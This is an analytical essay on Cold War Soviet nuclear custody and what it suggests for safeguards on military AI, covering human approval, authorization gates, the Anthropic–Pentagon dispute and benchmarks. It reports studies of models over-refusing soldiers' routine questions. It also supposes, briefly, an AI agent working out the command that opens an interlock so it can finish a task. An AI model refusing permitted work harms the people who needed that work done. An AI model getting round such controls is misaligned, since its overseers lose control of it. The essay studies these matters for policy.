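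General Issa Pliyev commanded the Soviet forces in Cuba. In September the defense ministry drafted an order that would have let him use tactical nuclear weapons against an invasion if he lost contact with Moscow, but Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky never signed it. Anatoly Gribkov, a general who helped plan the deployment, said 30 years later that commanders had received the same authority orally. Kramer maintains that Pliyev never had this authority during the crisis. The National Security Archive's editors think the units would almost certainly have fired at an American landing anyway.

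Moscow's orders during the crisis are better documented. Malinovsky forbade any use of nuclear weapons without explicit permission. On 26 October Pliyev apparently asked to move warheads closer to the missiles and to prepare the tactical ones for launch, but Moscow refused. Pliyev's cable is still missing, so Kramer infers the request from the reply and from former officials' recollections.

Pliyev may have moved some warheads before he got his answer. Soviet veterans told the journalist Michael Dobbs that on the afternoon of 26 October he sent warheads from the central store at Bejucal to medium-range missile sites, where they arrived at about noon the next day (National Security Archive, 2008). Beloborodov, however, had told Kramer in 1994 that no warhead left storage during the crisis and that none could have done so without his knowledge. Both accounts rest on memory, and Beloborodov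 had his own record to defend. If the veterans are right, a local commander was able to bypass the main Soviet safeguard on his own authority in less than a day.

Kramer found no technical locks on the Soviet weapons in Cuba that would have prevented unauthorized use. The National Security Archive's editors believe that crews could not have fired the medium-range missiles without codes from Moscow. Podvig's description of Soviet codes in this period may explain the difference. He writes that the General Staff gave units codes in advance to compare with the code in an order. Crews could use these codes to confirm that an order was genuine, but the codes would not have prevented them from firing without one.

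Control was weakest at sea. Four Soviet submarines sailed for Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo. On the night of 27 October one of them, B-59, surfaced to charge its batteries among American ships and aircraft, which shone searchlights and fired guns close by. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the submarines, told the National Security Archive in 2012 that B-59's captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war had begun. Savitsky ordered a dive and called for the nuclear torpedo, but a signaling officer was blocking the stairway. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, saw that the Americans were only signaling and calmed Savitsky down.

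Vadim Orlov, who led B-59's radio intercept team, gave a different account, which the National Security Archive has translated. He recalled that Savitsky consulted Arkhipov and the political officer and then decided to surface, which places the dangerous moment before the submarine surfaced. Neither Ketov nor Orlov witnessed the exchange on the conning tower. Arkhipov did, but he avoided discussing the torpedo in his only known public statement. In each account, other officers' judgment held the captain back. The 12th Main Directorate's troops could not have withheld the torpedo because it was already aboard.

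Soviet leaders were also less committed to central control than their later practice suggests. Khrushchev had considered giving Fidel Castro command of the tactical forces in Cuba. Even after the crisis, Moscow planned to train Cubans to take over the remaining weapons. Anastas Mikoyan, the deputy prime minister, spent three weeks negotiating with Castro and concluded that this would be too risky. On 22 November he told Castro that an "unpublished law", which he had probably made up, forbade the transfer. The last warheads left on 1 December. Kramer thinks the crisis made Moscow much stricter about control, though he concedes that the most important documents were still closed when he wrote.

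### Armed missiles under central control

The Soviet Union stopped keeping warheads separate from its land-based strategic missiles in the second half of the 1960s, when it began putting large numbers of these missiles in silos. Specialists mounted the warhead once the missile was in its silo, then handed the armed weapon to the launch crew. According to IEER, an American research institute, silo missiles eventually needed about a minute to launch and submarine missiles about 15 minutes.

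The Soviet Union stopped relying on keeping warheads at a distance and instead used technical barriers to launch. In peacetime, its strategic weapons could not physically carry out a launch order. The national leadership first had to send a "preliminary command", which connected the channels for the launch order but did not itself launch anything. A former Soviet official told Podvig in 2002 that designers aimed to make an unauthorized launch about as likely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. Kramer dates electronic locks on strategic missiles to the late 1960s and on tactical weapons to the early or mid-1970s.

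Until 1977, American Minuteman crews could apparently launch using only what was in their launch center. The Soviet missile force therefore seems to have combined a fast response with stricter central control than SAC's. This suggests that locks don't necessarily make a force slow, although the Soviet Union could design its locks and communications together, while Kennedy's first locks were added to existing weapons.

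Specialists have disagreed about whether Soviet leaders planned to launch on warning, meaning before any enemy warhead had exploded. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book that Podvig edited, describes it as the main option. The chapter relies largely on Bruce Blair's work, along with that of Valery Yarynich and Steven Zaloga, and concedes that there is "almost no information" about the system. By 2025 Podvig had concluded that the Soviet government considered launch on warning in the late 1960s and rejected it. In his account, the government planned to absorb an attack and then retaliate, and in the early 1980s it began preparing to fire during an attack, but only after the first explosions. His later view seems better supported, partly because Soviet radars could not have given leaders enough time to launch on warning. The Union of Concerned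 Scientists (2016) adds that the country had no warning system suitable for keeping missiles on alert until the early 1970s.

Higher alert created new hazards. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent an order to go on combat alert to about 30 missile force command centers. One division obeyed, and the rest recognized the mistake. Their skepticism was good for safety, but it might have worried a commander who needed a real order obeyed.

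The accident record was also different where warheads were joined to missiles. Two armed missiles exploded in their silos in 1967, early in the deployment. In 1977 a missile exploded while a crew was loading it into a submarine in Kamchatka, and its warhead fell into the water undamaged. Three submarines sank with 25 nuclear weapons. Podvig knows of no accident involving tactical weapons in storage or transit, and Soviet bombers seem to have taken off with nuclear weapons only for tests. Some accidents may still be secret, but the pattern is what we would expect if keeping warheads separate from their delivery systems made them safer.

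### Why the Soviet Union accepted the delay

Concern for safety is only one possible reason for the separation, and probably not the main one. Technical limits explain much of it in the early period. The first intercontinental missiles could not stay ready for long, so storing their warheads separately reduced readiness only slightly. When better missiles arrived, the Soviets mounted the warheads on them. But Soviet bombers could have stood alert with bombs aboard, as SAC's did, so technical limits do not explain why their bombs were kept in storage.

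Soviet planners expected a war to follow a long crisis, which would give them time to arm the bombers. This explanation fits the evidence better, because they kept the bombers and tactical weapons unarmed long after they had armed the missiles. They also planned to retaliate against fairly few targets, so they could lose much of the force and still hit them.

Political distrust, the most familiar explanation for Soviet custody practice, probably accounts for only part of it. It fits the KGB's role and the exclusion of the East Europeans, but a government that simply distrusted its officers was unlikely to give submarine captains nuclear torpedoes without locks.

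Readiness was sometimes a reason for central control. Kramer argues that sharing control with Soviet allies would have slowed the Warsaw Pact, since an East German official might hesitate to approve a strike on West Germany. The Soviet Union also moved warheads closer to the front. Agreements of 1961 and 1962 provided for sending them to Czechoslovakia in an emergency. A treaty of December 1965, whose title referred to increasing "combat readiness", allowed the Soviet Union to keep them there permanently at three sites.

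The Soviet example therefore shows that a nuclear power with different expectations could accept the same delay, but not that a military with SAC's war plans and fear of surprise attack would have done so.

### A strike on the leadership

Central control made the Soviet leadership an obvious target. According to the 2001 chapter, destroying the central command post and killing the top leaders could have prevented any retaliation. The Joint Chiefs had earlier had the same worry about coded locks, but Soviet central control extended the risk to the country's whole arsenal.

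The Soviet Union responded with reserve command posts and a system called Perimeter. Its command rockets would fly over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes, broadcasting the launch order and codes directly to the silos. A reserve post could order retaliation only if the leaders had given permission beforehand, sensors had detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and the post had lost contact with the leadership. Designers also considered a version that would launch automatically once activated, but the leadership rejected it, apparently because nobody could be sure of stopping it after a false alarm.

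Backups of this kind weaken the control they are meant to preserve, because adding people who can act if leaders are killed also adds people who could act without approval while those leaders are alive. A paper for the Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States cites a CIA warning from the 1990s that Russian unlock codes might be spread fairly widely among alternative command centers, and that some submarine crews might be able to launch on their own.

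### Whether the slower force still deterred

The United States did not attack the Soviet Union while Soviet warheads were in storage, even though Khrushchev and his advisers believed American strategic forces outnumbered theirs by about 17 to one. This is weak evidence against the deterrence premise, because American leaders may never have wanted such a war. The Soviet Union also had more than 550 shorter-range missiles, many probably aimed at Europe.

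Events in Cuba suggest a better reason why a slow force might deter. The CIA photographed the warhead stores at Bejucal and Managua but dismissed them because they had so little visible security. American planners assumed that warheads for the medium-range missiles were on the island but could not find them. An attacker who could not locate a few dozen warheads in Cuba could hardly count on finding every depot in the Soviet Union. Deterrence depended partly on an American president's fear that a strike would miss some warheads, whether or not they were on alert.

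The half of the premise about the outcome of a war looks much stronger. A surprise attack in 1962 would probably have destroyed most Soviet strategic weapons before anyone could arm them. One bomb on a depot might also have disarmed every missile or bomber that depended on it. Soviet planners evidently cared about this vulnerability, since they armed their silo missiles once the technology allowed it.

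How much delay a country can accept depends on how much of its force it needs to use. According to a later Soviet document that Podvig cites, an attack would destroy about 85 percent of the mobile missile launchers, but the rest could still hit 80 targets in the United States. The American force of 1962 had far more to spare. Even if a safety device had kept a tenth of its alert weapons from being used, about 1,360 would have remained. That loss might have disrupted SAC's target list, but it is very unlikely to have tempted Khrushchev to attack.

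## The readiness argument in disputes over military AI

In his January 2026 AI strategy for the Department of War, the administration's additional name for the Defense Department, US Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how closely an AI system's behavior matches what the people responsible for it intend.

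Hegseth gave no estimate of either risk, and told officials that they "must accept" the comparison. He was mostly talking about how quickly the department adopts new systems, not how quickly a weapon responds to an order. Three months of testing delays a model's deployment by three months but doesn't make the model slower once it is in use.

The current disputes involve four kinds of safeguard, which could reduce readiness in different ways:

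| Safeguard | Example | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval | An operator confirms each target before a drone attacks | People are too slow, or jamming cuts them off from the weapon |
| Automated checks | Software compares a planned strike with a list of protected sites | The check takes time and may block a valid order |
| Refusal by the model | A chatbot will not answer a question about explosives | Help fails when a soldier needs it |
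| Limits in a supplier's contract | A company forbids use in fully autonomous weapons | A private firm decides what the military may do, and might cut it off in a war |

### Human approval

American policy does not require a person to approve every attack. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that, contrary to some news reports, American policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. The main rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself once someone has activated it. Operators watch some autonomous weapons and can stop them.

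All of the Pentagon's autonomous weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can meet this requirement by assessing the situation and deciding to launch a weapon that then picks its own targets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The wording is deliberately vague. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* cites a 2016 statement in which American diplomats explained that the right level of judgment depends on the circumstances.

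The directive requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before they enter service. It exempts supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks", as long as they fire at equipment, not people. This is a concession to the readiness argument where it is strongest, because a ship's crew facing a volley of missiles has no time to approve every shot. The exemption covers only the senior review, so an operator still has to supervise the weapon.

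Jamming is a harder problem, because if a drone has to ask permission before it attacks, an enemy can disarm it by blocking its radio. The Joint Chiefs similarly feared that a coded lock would disarm a unit that had lost contact with headquarters. Russia has already deployed a drone, the V2U, that can reportedly find and attack targets without a radio link.

One answer is to get the approval before the link fails. When Ukraine attacked Russian airfields in June 2025, operators selected the targets, and the drones could keep flying toward them after losing the signal. This works well for parked aircraft. Just Security describes a harder case, in which a commander sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the commander's approval still covers each tank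 or whether the swarm is now choosing its own targets.

The objection that people are too slow applies to some tasks more than others. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven, a targeting system made by Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That is about one every 86 seconds. If checking a target takes one officer five minutes, four officers on duty at a time could check them all. For planned strikes, human approval therefore mainly requires more staff. When a single decision has to be made in seconds, approval does slow it down, and extra officers do not help.

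Approval also guarantees little if the reviewers have bad information. One strike in that war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to press reports citing American officials, the causes were outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault.

The rules may soon change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive. The deadline passed on 3 September, but the 2023 version still appears to be the latest public one. A 2023 law requires the secretary to notify the congressional defense committees of any change within 30 days and to explain it.

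A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to oppose a rushed update. He warned that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that allies might respond by closing their bases or airspace to American forces. An enemy that knew this might trick a poorly tested weapon into causing such an incident. Gallego also argued from readiness, but for keeping the safeguards, in a way similar to Carl Carlson at Sandia in 1959. Like Hegseth, he did not estimate the risk.

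### What the United States and China have agreed

If two rivals both keep people in charge of their weapons, neither falls behind by doing so. This is the appeal of an understanding Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described on 20 November 2026, after Trump met Chinese president Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. Bessent told CNBC that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with "SI", or superintelligence, the administration's term for advanced AI. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as adding that it "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

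Trump and Xi's agreement to keep humans in charge of military AI does not seem to be in writing. Voice of America reported in November that no written statement released after the talks mentioned it. China's account was more general and said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

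A nuclear launch would surely count as a "major" military action, but it is much less clear whether a drone attack on a few trucks would. "Involved" is also weaker than "in charge", and a commander who launches an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09 is already involved in the decision, so the United States could probably keep Bessent's promise without changing anything. It would also be difficult to check the other side's compliance, because a drone that waits for approval may look exactly like one that doesn't.

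### Testing and other checks

In his strategy, Hegseth is more hostile to delays before a system enters service. His list of "blockers" includes testing, certification and the security approvals software needs to run on military networks. He told officials to judge tradeoffs "as if we were at war", and set up a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. Directive 3000.09 is department policy, not law, so the board might in principle be able to waive parts of it, although Hegseth did not mention the directive. In a speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he described testing and contracting barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

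Other officials make similar arguments. A spokesperson for the military's counter-drone task force said that it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). The department also wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating by 1 October 2027. If Congress does not pass the necessary legislation, the secretary can delegate powers he already has, according to a planning memo described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

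The case for hurrying is reasonable. Hegseth wants the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release. Suppose a better model comes out every six months. The military would have the newest model half the time if testing takes 90 days, and five-sixths of the time if it takes 30. The gain could be large if an enemy is using the new model to find weaknesses in American networks, and trivial if the model is only slightly better at summarizing reports.

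The shorter test also leaves less time to find faults, and each new model may have faults that tests of the old one would not reveal. The strategy gives no figures for how long testing or certification takes now, so the time its measures would save is unknown. However, Hegseth ordered officials to start measuring how quickly projects deploy AI and to report monthly. If the department publishes those figures alongside the faults that testing catches, outsiders could begin to compare deployment speed with the faults found.

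Trump's June memorandum is more balanced. It calls for eliminating "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also requires "rigorous" testing and reliable, controllable systems. It gave officials 120 days to submit standard test methods.

Software can often complete automated checks before each action in well under a second, so delay is a smaller worry than the risk that a check will block a valid order. An officer would need to know how often that happens and how quickly someone could override the check, and there seem to be no public figures on either.

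### How often models refuse

There is more evidence on refusals, though it is thin and comes partly from a company with a commercial interest in the subject. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) work at EdgeRunner AI, which makes AI models for the military. For *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, they asked US Army veterans, including one with 20 years in the Special Forces, to write 221 questions that soldiers would realistically and commonly ask but that a model might classify as unsafe. The researchers then put the questions to 31 publicly available models.

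The models did badly, with answer rates ranging from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 66.7 percent for DeepSeek R1. Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered 46.6 percent and refused 33.5 percent. Most of its other replies were evasive or blank, and the blanks probably came from separate filters that a supplier could easily change for a military customer. One of EdgeRunner's own military models refused about 97 percent.

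The company chose questions that models were likely to refuse, so these rates are higher than a soldier would see in ordinary use. If one question in 100 were of this kind, and a model refused half of those and no others, it would refuse one question in 200 overall.

Refusal rates depend heavily on which questions a test asks. On *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a second test with questions based on military doctrine, the highest refusal rate reported for any model was 1.7 percent. GPT-5 Mini answered about 94 percent of these questions correctly but refused about 95 percent of the veterans' questions.

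Even among the doctrine questions, refusals tended to come on high-stakes ones, such as when a force may open fire or how it must treat detainees. A low average refusal rate could therefore hide a serious problem. But wrong answers were much more common than refusals. Claude 4.5 Haiku refused about 1 percent of the questions and got roughly another 6 percent wrong. For a commander who wants a dependable system, the errors look like the bigger problem, particularly since a wrong answer may be harder to notice than a refusal.

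Neither test measured the consequences of a refusal. A planner at a desk can rephrase the question, try another model or open the manual, and may lose a few minutes. If nobody is watching an automated process, a refusal could stop it entirely. The models in both tests are also older than those on sale in late 2026, and a version made for the military may behave differently from the public one.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

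The fourth safeguard, a supplier's contractual limits, led to the largest dispute. In July 2025 the department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's Claude reportedly became the department's most-used frontier model. Reports also linked Claude to the January 2026 operation that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro.

Anthropic then reportedly asked how the military was using Claude. According to the Congressional Research Service, the inquiry made officials worry that the company might disapprove of some operations and try to restrict them. The Pentagon asked Anthropic and other suppliers to allow use for "all lawful purposes". Hegseth's January strategy had already called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and for "any lawful use" clauses in AI contracts within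 180 days.

Anthropic was reportedly willing to change many of its rules, but it would not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth directed the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and to bar defense contractors from working with it. He gave the military up to six months to switch to other products.

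The company's case for limiting autonomous weapons was mainly about reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that such weapons might prove "critical for our national defense", but argued that "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". If he is right, the limit does little harm to readiness, because a weapon that attacks the wrong targets does not help a commander. The department was not publicly known to be using Claude or any other frontier model in such weapons, so the limit did not interrupt any known operation. The ban on mass surveillance concerned civil liberties and had little to do with readiness.

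The government's case does not depend on whether Amodei was right about reliability. It wants elected leaders and their officers, not a company, to decide which lawful uses are acceptable. It also worries about suppliers that can influence their products after delivery. Unlike a bomb manufacturer, an AI company might be able to switch off a model it has already delivered, or alter it so that it does some tasks badly. The June memorandum therefore requires that no company be able to disable or degrade an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.

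This is a strong argument against giving a supplier that kind of access. It is weaker against limits written into a contract, because a contract clause cannot stop a running model. If the military ran Claude on computers that Anthropic could not reach, a disagreement over its use would end in a lawsuit, and the model would keep working in the meantime. The supplier could still refuse to provide the next version. Hegseth's plan to install new models within 30 days of release would make the department more dependent on its suppliers for new versions.

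Vague limits are another problem for the military. People disagree about what counts as a fully autonomous weapon, as the example of the scattered tanks suggests. An officer planning an operation might not know whether the company would object, and so might avoid a useful tool. A more precise contract could reduce the uncertainty, though probably not for weapons that nobody has invented yet.

The government's response also reduced readiness, at least in the short term, because the military had to replace a model it used widely. Officials could reasonably accept that loss if the response deterred other suppliers from setting conditions. The June memorandum extends the policy by requiring agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against it, with waivers of up to a year for urgent needs.

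### In court

Anthropic sued in two courts in March because the department had relied on two separate laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one of the designations unlawful. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the court considered that designation unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

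On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had sufficient grounds to conclude that keeping Claude in its systems was a national-security risk covered by the law (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer adds that the majority accepted the argument about Anthropic's ability to influence its models.

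On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without "any evidence of hostility or bad motive". It also complains that it did not get the notice and chance to respond that Congress required.

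On 20 November, when the court had not yet decided whether to rehear the case, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it probably would. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. A rehearing would settle whether the designation was lawful, but not whether Claude is reliable enough for an autonomous weapon or how much readiness the military would lose by accepting Anthropic's limits.

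## Which lessons carry over to AI safeguards that add delay or refusal

Writers disagree about whether nuclear weapons are a useful guide to designing checks on military AI. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, thought they were. In *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for the Washington think tank CNAS, he argued that military superiority is not the same as security. Superior weapons may deter an attack, but they don't prevent accidents, because deterrence "discourages malevolence, not inadvertence". Danzig expected the national security establishment to lose control of some of what it created. He wanted designers to plan for failure from the start, because regaining control is very expensive once a military depends on a technology.

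Danzig did not think nuclear weapons were a close match for AI. In Breaking Defense's *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI* (2018), he pointed out that nuclear weapons cannot think, copy themselves or change the code that controls them.

Other writers think the comparison does more harm than good. A 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argued that the differences outweigh the similarities, because tens of firms and countries develop AI and its spread is much harder to limit. Horowitz and Kahn (2025) objected in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that a nuclear framework inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for each sector. Gibbons (2026) argued in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

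These critics mostly object to a different comparison. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They mostly borrow from deterrence, treaties, inspection agencies and the regulation of nuclear power, and barely mention the safety devices inside weapons. Software spreads easily, which is a serious problem for a treaty but matters much less to a military deciding what checks to put in its own systems. Two other objections Hatz lists, the speed of AI progress and the role of private firms, do apply to those checks.

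Hatz also argues that a comparison can be useful even when it fails, because it can show why a nuclear measure would not work for AI.

### Locks and links in software

The closest equivalent to a coded lock is an authorization gate, software that blocks any command to a weapon unless someone entitled to give the order has digitally signed it. *Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) calls this kind of safeguard "integrity of command" and recommends borrowing it from nuclear forces. Authorization gates share two problems with coded locks. A unit that has lost contact cannot receive the signed command it needs, and storing the signing key next to the weapon defeats the gate's purpose.

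The analogy is limited because a code unlocked a bomb that could do only one thing, while an order to an AI system can authorize many different actions. Torges gives the example of an order to take and hold an island, which subordinates have to divide into many smaller orders. If an AI system does this, a signature on the first order proves that the order is genuine, but not that the smaller ones are what the commander had in mind.

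One government held the codes for American bombs in Europe, but two NATO countries could run the same autonomous system with different thresholds for lethal action. Oktenli (2026), in *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question*, asks whose rules would apply in that case. He wants each country to declare its threshold in machine-readable form before the system enters service. A gate could then apply the stricter threshold, though the ally with looser rules would probably call that a loss of readiness.

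A strong link corresponds to an interlock that responds only to a signal nothing else in the system produces. A drone's release circuit, for example, might ignore everything the targeting software sends except one dedicated command. Some AI models instead refuse in response to common words. *ARMOR 2025* found that terms such as "engage" and "hostile intent", which soldiers use all the time, seemed to trigger some models' violence filters and block questions about lawful conduct. The arming switches at Goldsboro had a similar weakness, since they responded to a kind of current found all over the aircraft, which could have armed a bomb.

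Lightning or damaged wires could produce a strong link's signal only by accident, but an enemy might imitate it deliberately. So might an AI agent that has worked out which command opens the interlock and needs it open to finish a task. The signal therefore has to be secret as well as unusual, and the AI system must have no way to produce it. That makes the interlock partly a coded lock, although Sandia had good reasons for keeping the two functions separate.

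A weak link resembles a system that fails inert, such as a drone that permanently loses the ability to fire if its sensors fail a self-test. Danzig mentioned similar built-in off switches. The computer worm Stuxnet, for instance, was set to shut down after a certain time.

Of the three comparisons, the one with weak links is the least apt. Disabling a bomb that is already on fire does no further harm because nobody needs it, but an AI system may fail while people are relying on it. Breaking Defense describes the crash of Air France flight 447, which killed all 228 people aboard after a minor sensor fault made the autopilot switch off and return control to a pilot who was not ready for it. Weak links also work because heat reliably destroys them before the strong link. Software doesn't fail in such a reliable order, and a model can be badly wrong about a target while passing every self-test.

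### Refusal and the people it replaces

None of the nuclear devices could judge whether an order was right. The nearest thing to a refusal came from people, such as the Soviet officers who, in the mid-1970s, recognized that an order to go on combat alert was a mistake.

Subordinates sometimes question a strange order, carry it out slowly or refuse it because it is plainly illegal. Torges calls this kind of independent judgment an important safety valve. If perfectly obedient machines replace these subordinates, a bad order meets no resistance, whether it comes from a hacker, a plotter or a faulty system. A model that refuses orders on narrow grounds, such as illegality, would restore some of that resistance.

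Torges expects militaries to accept safeguards that protect a commander's control and to resist those that constrain the commander. The history of the coded lock supports this only if one specifies which commander is meant. The White House pushed for the lock, which strengthened the president's control, while the Joint Chiefs at first saw no need for a device that limited officers in the field. Headquarters may likewise favor an authorization gate on an AI system that is unpopular with the units that have to wait for approval.

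### Differences that change the argument

A working lock opens whenever someone enters the right code, but an AI model judges whether to refuse, and its judgment can be wrong or change with its settings. In tests by FitzGerald and colleagues, Grok 4.1 Fast refused about 42 percent of the veterans' questions when it answered directly and 83 percent when it reasoned first. An air force would not accept that much variation in a lock. Some models also deflect by giving a vague answer or changing the subject, as MiniMax M2 did on 21 percent of the questions. Deflection is harder to notice than a shut lock, because a tired planner might not see that an answer has left out the important part.

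Nuclear weapons sit unused for decades, while an AI system may work all day. This makes a safeguard's failure rate much easier to measure in an AI system. At 1,000 requests a day, the roughly 3,000 trials needed to confirm a failure rate below one in 1,000 would take three days. But constant use also increases the risk. Carl Walske's one-in-a-million limit applied to each accident, and accidents happened about once a year. If an AI system had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster on each request, then at 1,000 requests a day it would have about a 31 percent chance of causing at least one within a year.

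Unlike a bomb's switches, which stayed the same until someone opened the bomb, software can change after approval. A supplier can replace a model overnight, so a refusal rate measured in March may be wrong by April. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) points out that existing approaches to governing autonomous weapons mostly assumed that the systems follow fixed rules and do not adapt. An approval should therefore apply to one version, and the military should repeat the tests after each update. Every copy of a model also has the same flaws, much as the same corrosion disabled many W47 warheads. Torges proposes limiting how much of the force any one system can reach and avoiding a single shared vulnerability.

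The government commissioned its nuclear locks and could order changes to them. Private companies make the leading AI models, mostly for civilian customers, so the government may have to negotiate changes to their safeguards. As the Anthropic dispute showed, the two sides may not agree on what a safeguard is for.

Delay on a battlefield may lead to deaths the same day, and this difference from the nuclear case most favors the officer's side. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so no battle has been lost because a lock was slow to open. Refusing a request for supporting fire could kill the soldiers who asked for it, though wrongly approving one can kill people just as quickly.

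### Putting the four premises to an objector

Officers who object to AI safeguards usually rely on the same four premises as the officers who objected to locks and switches on nuclear weapons, and each premise can be restated as a question.

**Has anyone measured the delay?** The useful figures are the share of valid requests that the safeguard blocks in ordinary work and the time it takes to get a block lifted. *ARMOR 2025* measured the first, which it calls the false refusal rate, but only on multiple-choice questions. The test did not cover enemy deception or broken communications, which are likely to matter in a war. A unit could measure the second by timing its own overrides for a week.

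A safeguard's delay matters much more to a ship under missile attack than to a planner preparing next week's strikes. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper by the American advocacy group ARI, grants that autonomy is valuable when decisions have to be fast or communications are down, but argues that these are also the conditions in which current models are most fragile, operators trust them too readily and no human can step in. If this is right, urgency is a better reason to look for a faster check than to go without one.

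The absence of accidents was weak evidence that nuclear weapons were safe, and it is weak evidence for AI systems too. A better record would count the near-accidents in which a safeguard stopped a wrong attack and note how many other safeguards were left. An article in War on the Rocks proposes a numerical limit on the probability of an accidental launch when AI is used in nuclear command and control, because a promise of human oversight does not define how much risk is acceptable. Walske had much the same idea in 1968. Such a limit is useful only if someone can show that a system meets it, which Sandia found very hard even for switches.

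Two accidents with the Patriot air defense system during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, recounted by Breaking Defense, suggest that trained people and rules may not be enough. In the first, the computer mistook a British jet for an enemy, the operator did not override it in time, and both of the jet's crew died. The Army then ordered its Patriot units to stop using automatic mode, but one unit switched it back on because of a misunderstood order, and an American Navy pilot was killed. A human check can fail when there is little time, and a rule can fail when someone misunderstands an order.

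Danzig's more general complaint was that an operator who gets all their information from a machine is not an independent check on it. NTI (2025) reports a similar worry among its science advisers, who thought keeping a human in the loop of nuclear decisions might be necessary but not sufficient. People do better when they have time and a second source of information.

### Making sure the safeguard is real

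Human review can become a formality without anyone deciding that it should. Someone who approves 1,000 targets in a 12-hour shift has 43 seconds for each. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation wants AI systems to explain their recommendations in terms people can read before anyone acts on them, but this would help only if reviewers had time to read the explanations.

The Minuteman panels suggest testing more directly whether the safeguard stops what it should. During an exercise, inspectors could add 20 wrong targets to the queue, such as a hospital labeled as a depot, and count how many the reviewers reject. They should also find out how often people override the automated checks and whether anyone has left an override on, as the Air Force did with the bombs on its F-4s.

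Somebody also has to keep raising the problems that tests reveal. Sandia could do this for decades because it had long-serving experts and money that the generals did not control. Military AI has no obvious equivalent. The supplier knows the model best but wants to sell it, and a test office inside a military command answers to people who want the system in service. Danzig favored outside "red teams" that look for faults. His report reproduces a checklist from IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, for people starting a program. It includes the question of whose red-team opinion they would particularly respect, which is good to settle early, before anyone knows whose criticism will be inconvenient. For nuclear forces, NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls for new reviews in every nuclear-armed country that take AI into account.

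The advocate will need reports of small failures, which Sandia often did not receive. Hatz reviewed a proposal that AI developers decide in advance which events they must report. One possible rule is to report any event in which a single remaining safeguard prevented a wrong attack. The four armed bombs of 1962 did not count as an accident, but they might well have qualified under such a rule. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) also recommends incident reporting and argues that AI governance has to work at "software speed". If several units share a model, this could mean warning all of them within hours. Danzig also wanted the United States to agree on reporting systems with its opponents, since their accidents could become American problems.

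### A hypothetical targeting aid

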